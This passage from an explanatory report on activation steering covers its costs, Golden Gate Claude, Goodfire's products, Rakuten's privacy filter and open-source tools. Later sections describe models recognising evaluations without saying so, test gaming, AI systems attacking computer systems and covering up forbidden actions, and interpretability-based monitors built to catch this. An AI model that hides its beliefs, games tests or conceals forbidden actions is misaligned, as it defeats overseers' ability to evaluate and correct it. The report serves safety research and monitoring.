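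Anyone who wants to steer therefore usually has to run a model with downloadable weights. Gemma 2 9B needs 18.5 gigabytes of GPU memory for its weights alone, and the GPU costs the same whether or not it is busy. In the EasySteer tests, the unsteered model generated 68 tokens per second with one long request at a time and 7,563 with many requests at once. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its GPUs running near the higher rate, but a company with only occasional requests can't, and could pay about a hundred times as much per token on the same hardware. Replacing an instruction with a vector saves far too little to offset this difference.

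### Replacing the model

A prompt is text, so an operator can give it to a new model and test whether it still works. Training examples can also be reused, except any that the old model wrote. In AxBench, for example, Gemma wrote the training examples that didn't contain the concept.

When an operator switches to a new model, the old vectors and adapters usually don't work. If the new model's residual stream has a different width, the software can't add the old vector. Even if the width is the same, the vector's direction may represent something else. Vectors sometimes work on a close relative of the original model, as in the reasoning experiments, but not reliably. The operator therefore has to run the examples through the new model, choose a layer and compute the vector again. LoRA adapters, HyperSteer and FLAS need retraining, and an SAE needs both retraining and new labels.

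Steering strengths tuned on one model also don't transfer reliably to another. When Fan and colleagues steered with directions taken from linear probes, the strengths that worked on Llama 3.2 3B were less than one-twentieth of those that worked on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. In SteerScope, the best strength for difference in means rose from 0.8 on the 2B model to 1.2 on the 9B model, while the best strength for prompt-imitating modules in a single layer fell from 4 to 2.5.

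Repeating the search takes little time or money in itself. For 500 concepts, a search like AxBench's requires 35,000 answers of up to 128 tokens. Generating them would take about eight minutes at the speed EasySteer reached with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 105,000 ratings would cost about $6 if each cost as much as an AxBench example.

Checking for side effects takes much more computing than searching for a strength. For one concept at one strength, SteerScope's tests require up to 48,000 generated tokens and 220 multiple-choice questions, while the search takes at most 9,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues ran the most compute-intensive tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts. Prompts also need retesting with a new model, which can respond to them differently, but someone with no knowledge of the model's internals can rewrite a failed prompt in minutes.

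## Reports from practice: what companies and developers have done with internal controls

Few customers can steer a commercial language model, but for 24 hours in May 2024 a developer let the public talk to one it had steered. Since then, a start-up has tried to sell steering as a product, AI developers have used it in safety tests, and programmers have added it to open-source software. The best-documented uses in working products read a model's activations without changing them.

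### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic turned up the feature's strength and let visitors to its chat website talk to the modified model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, describes asking it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the pelican's "striking orange color".

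Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden instruction or further training, and called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic adjusted a single feature, but the effect on behaviour was imprecise, and most answers mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. A sentence in the prompt would have been a better way to make a chatbot recommend the bridge to tourists.

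Anthropic presented the model as a research demonstration, warned that it might behave in jarring ways, and said it wanted people to see what interpretability research could do. The demonstration was good evidence that the model used this feature in writing its answers, because the answers changed as expected from the feature's label. But Anthropic had millions of features to choose from, so one striking success doesn't show how well a typical feature would work. The company also hoped to adjust features related to deception or dangerous code in the same way. Its study of social bias later that year found that adjusting a feature often had effects beyond those expected from its label.

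### A steering product for developers

Goodfire made the most visible attempt to turn steering into a business. In November 2024 its chief executive, Eric Ho, argued for steering in the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He wrote that developers spend hours rewording prompts, and that each change can break something that used to work. He also argued that fine-tuning takes data, money and expertise, and can teach a model accidental patterns in the examples. Adjusting a feature, he said, would be as easy as trying a new prompt.

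Most of the proposed uses involved turning features up or down. A company with ten types of customer could keep one prompt and adjust features for conciseness and technical detail, instead of maintaining ten prompts. Users could set their assistant's style with sliders. A customer service agent could offer larger discounts when a feature showed that the customer was angry. Ho did not expect steering to replace prompts, and recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model new knowledge.

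Ho drew these ideas partly from customers who had come to Goodfire with problems that prompting and fine-tuning hadn't solved. Their experiences help show what people want from steering, but not how often it is the better choice, because people whose prompts worked had no reason to contact the company and those whose steering failed had little reason to publish the result. There was also no control group of similar customers who spent the same effort on a better prompt.

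Goodfire released the product itself, Ember, in December 2024 and described it as the first hosted interpretability service of its kind. Developers could use it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B without running the models themselves, which removed one of the main practical obstacles to steering. Goodfire acknowledged that the right features and steering strengths were difficult to find in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, and offered Auto Steer to find them.

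Ember also offered conditional steering against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. When the model's features matched the pattern of a jailbreak, the software turned up a feature for refusal. Goodfire, which sold the service, chose the features and ran its own test on a public set of jailbreak prompts. It reported much greater resistance with no loss of performance or speed and no extra cost.

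People outside Goodfire were less impressed with Auto Steer. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared it with prompting on ten goals, with 30 prompts per goal, on both Llama models. Prompting did best overall. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the intended behaviour than prompting, although adding a prompt improved its results. Sprejer and colleagues found Auto Steer stronger than prompting, but it reduced accuracy.

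Selling direct access to features also created a safety problem, because a customer could amplify a harmful one. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before launch, and researchers had to ask for access to them. The precaution was reasonable, but it also prevented ordinary customers from suppressing those features, which would have been one of the product's more valuable uses.

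Goodfire still presented Ember as its platform in April 2025, when it published *Announcing Our $50M Series A*. In February 2026, the company added a notice to Ho's article saying that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration and programming interface. Ember had lasted about 14 months. The notice gives no reason, but several are plausible: customers may have found prompts good enough, the Llama models were ageing, and Goodfire had found other uses for its staff.

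### Rakuten's privacy filter

The Japanese technology company Rakuten, one of Ember's early users, later used SAE features in a working product to detect personal information rather than to control a model's output. Rakuten's AI agents receive messages from the public, and the company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system in unusual detail.

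A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the model that answers it. At every token, an SAE with 32,768 features converts the activation from a middle layer into feature scores. A small classifier then uses these scores to predict whether the token is part of a piece of personal information. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the classifier only on invented messages, so it had to work on real ones without having been trained on any.

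On real messages, the SAE classifier found more of the personal information than classifiers that read the raw activations. It reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the information. Larger models could do the task from an instruction alone, but Goodfire estimates that those with comparable accuracy cost from 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much.

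The gap between 96% and 51% overstates the advantage of reading activations, because the classifier was trained on examples and the instruction included none. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, is a fairer comparison. An exact match required marking precisely the right tokens, and a partial match required at least half of them, so marking five tokens of an eight-token address counted only as a partial match. DeBERTa found as many exact matches as the SAE classifier and more partial ones.

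Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning would be the right choice in some settings, but argues for the SAE because a company often needs many filters. Once Llama and the SAE are running, another small classifier adds almost nothing to the cost and can't disturb the existing ones, whereas adding a filter to a fine-tuned model would require more training or a second copy of the model. This argument is convincing for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but much less so for one that only needs to find phone numbers.

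Rakuten deployed the SAE classifiers, and Goodfire calls this deployment the first known business use of SAEs to screen inputs to a language model. The deployment is stronger evidence than the use cases for Ember, because a customer adopted the system and Goodfire published a comparison in which its own method did not perform best.

### From steering to monitoring and training

By the time Goodfire deprecated Ember, it was selling a broader platform for examining training data, changing what models learn and monitoring them in use. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, describes the platform and announces $150 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its main example of improving a language model is training with probe-based rewards, which reduced made-up facts. Goodfire said it would work closely with a selected group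 of partners, whereas Ember had been open to any developer.

Goodfire's current product, Silico, is also available only on request. *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it to teams that train or fine-tune their own models, whereas the company's earlier product, Ember, was for people who used somebody else's. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model's internals, and is supposed to find faults such as reliance on accidental patterns in the data.

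Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he is fairly optimistic about monitoring but thinks developers will ultimately have to control what models learn during training. He also thinks developers should avoid some training techniques because they are likely to cause problems.

Goodfire still does some steering. Its staff demonstrated it live for the podcast Latent Space on Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. They switched on a feature for Gen-Z slang in several layers, and the model could still use its tools. This shows that steering is technically possible on a very large model, but slang is an easy test, and the staff could have asked for it in a prompt.

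Investors and larger developers have taken an interest in the wider research on interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. The talks don't show that steering works better than other methods.

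### Making a model less aware of a test

AI developers use steering internally when they test models before release. In these tests, they put a model in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does. If the model recognizes the situation as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Telling it that the situation is real might not work, and could even make it more likely to treat the situation as a test. Fine-tuning it to stop doing so would produce a different model from the one the developer plans to release.

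In 2025, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being evaluated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, uses this work as its motivating example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) notes that simple steering worked better here than complicated methods. He used the case to explain why his team had given up on fully understanding models and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific safety problems.

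Steering suits this job better than most products. Researchers can try many steering strengths, discard those that make the model incoherent, and keep any side effects away from users. Their experiments can also be informative even if the steered model doesn't work well on every request.

Side effects of steering can still mislead them. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally and in 8% when steered, its awareness of the test may have been suppressing misbehavior, or steering may have damaged its safety training, as vectors for harmless traits sometimes do. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps to separate these explanations, because if they also raise the rate to 8%, the increase is weak evidence about awareness. A rate that stays at 2% is reassuring only if the vector really made the model less aware, and the model might also represent awareness in other directions.

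Researchers can also look for awareness without suppressing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that turns activations into text. The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that omits something important tends to score worse.

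Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and in principle the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the audit findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

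### Monitors at Anthropic

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research.

One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the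 models were representing internally when they did so.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, but they can still be useful alongside other safeguards that may catch what they miss.

These monitors control a model less directly than steering does. An alarm can lead the operator to block an answer, start an investigation or change the training, but it doesn't alter the activation that caused it. Monitoring therefore avoids steering's side effects on ordinary answers, although false alarms cause other problems. It also relies on detecting concepts, and in AxBench vectors worked far better for detecting concepts than for producing them.

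Financial firms are exploring similar monitoring. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI through its internal mechanisms. Banks have an interest in explaining automated decisions, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning can replace internal monitoring for that purpose.

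### Steering in open-source software

Developers who run open models need software that is fast and can change activations. The popular serving program vLLM was built for speed, but Ko and Chen (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v0* that it gave users too little access to a model's internal states for steering or for detecting attacks from attention patterns. They wrote a plug-in at IBM Research that supports both uses. Xu and colleagues had already built EasySteer on vLLM for much the same reason. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire describes having to modify a copy of a serving program to steer a version of Kimi K2 while it was reasoning.

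Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, comes from the UK government's AI safety researchers and works on models with up to a trillion parameters. It can also apply a different vector to each request in a batch, by looking up where each request begins and ends and changing only that request's tokens. If one user's request takes up tokens 1 to 100 and another's takes up tokens 101 to 150, a vector for the second user affects only the last 50.

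The plug-in's developers wanted to study large models because some behaviours may not appear in small ones. They cite research that found signs of test awareness in Kimi K2.5 and of test gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, but not in smaller models. The plug-in lets researchers question a model, steer it and run lie detectors on it in the same batch. It works only on the residual stream, so anyone who wants to steer attention heads or individual neurons has to extend it or use a slower tool.

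People who don't want to run a model themselves can steer one over the internet with Neuronpedia, the website that supplied AxBench's feature labels. Users can upload their own steering vectors, specifying a model, a layer and a default strength. The interface returns both the steered and the normal answer, which is convenient for experiments but unnecessary in most products.

These tools show that several groups wanted to steer models and found existing software inadequate, but they are weak evidence of commercial adoption. A download could come from a student, a safety researcher or a company, and someone who installs a steering tool may use it only to record activations. *vLLM-Lens* describes uses in research and safety auditing, where a tool can be valuable even if no product depends on it.

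### Models that take no written instructions

Many models other than language models don't take written instructions, so the only alternatives to controlling them through activations are further training, changing the input, or selecting among the outputs. Fel and colleagues' bird classifier is a simple example, since nobody can tell an image classifier in words to ignore the background.

Image and music generators fall in between, because many of them accept text but follow it imprecisely. Ho suggested using features to increase the number of balloons in a picture by 20%, remove dogs from one part of it, or reduce the trumpets in a song, which he argued prompting alone couldn't do. Current image models can often remove an object on request, so removing dogs is a weaker example than it was in 2024. Small changes in quantity are a better example, but only if a feature for balloons changes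 their number and not, say, their size.

Goodfire has also worked with a diffusion model that designs materials by turning random noise into a candidate material over many small steps. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that feeding information from the model's internals back into this process produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties.

Whether the feedback is worth using depends on its cost. Suppose the ordinary model produces 100 viable candidates out of 1,000, and feedback raises that to 130. A laboratory could also get 130 by generating 1,300 candidates without feedback, so if generation were the only expense, feedback would be worthwhile only if it added less than 30% to the cost of each candidate. But laboratories also have to check candidates through simulation or physical experiments. If checking is expensive, testing 1,000 candidates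 instead of 1,300 could justify much slower generation.

The clearest result in biology has come from studying a model's internals. Goodfire examined a model built by the company Prima Mente to analyse epigenetic data, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. The researchers identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Other scientists can test the biomarkers on new patients without trusting Goodfire's interpretation of the model.
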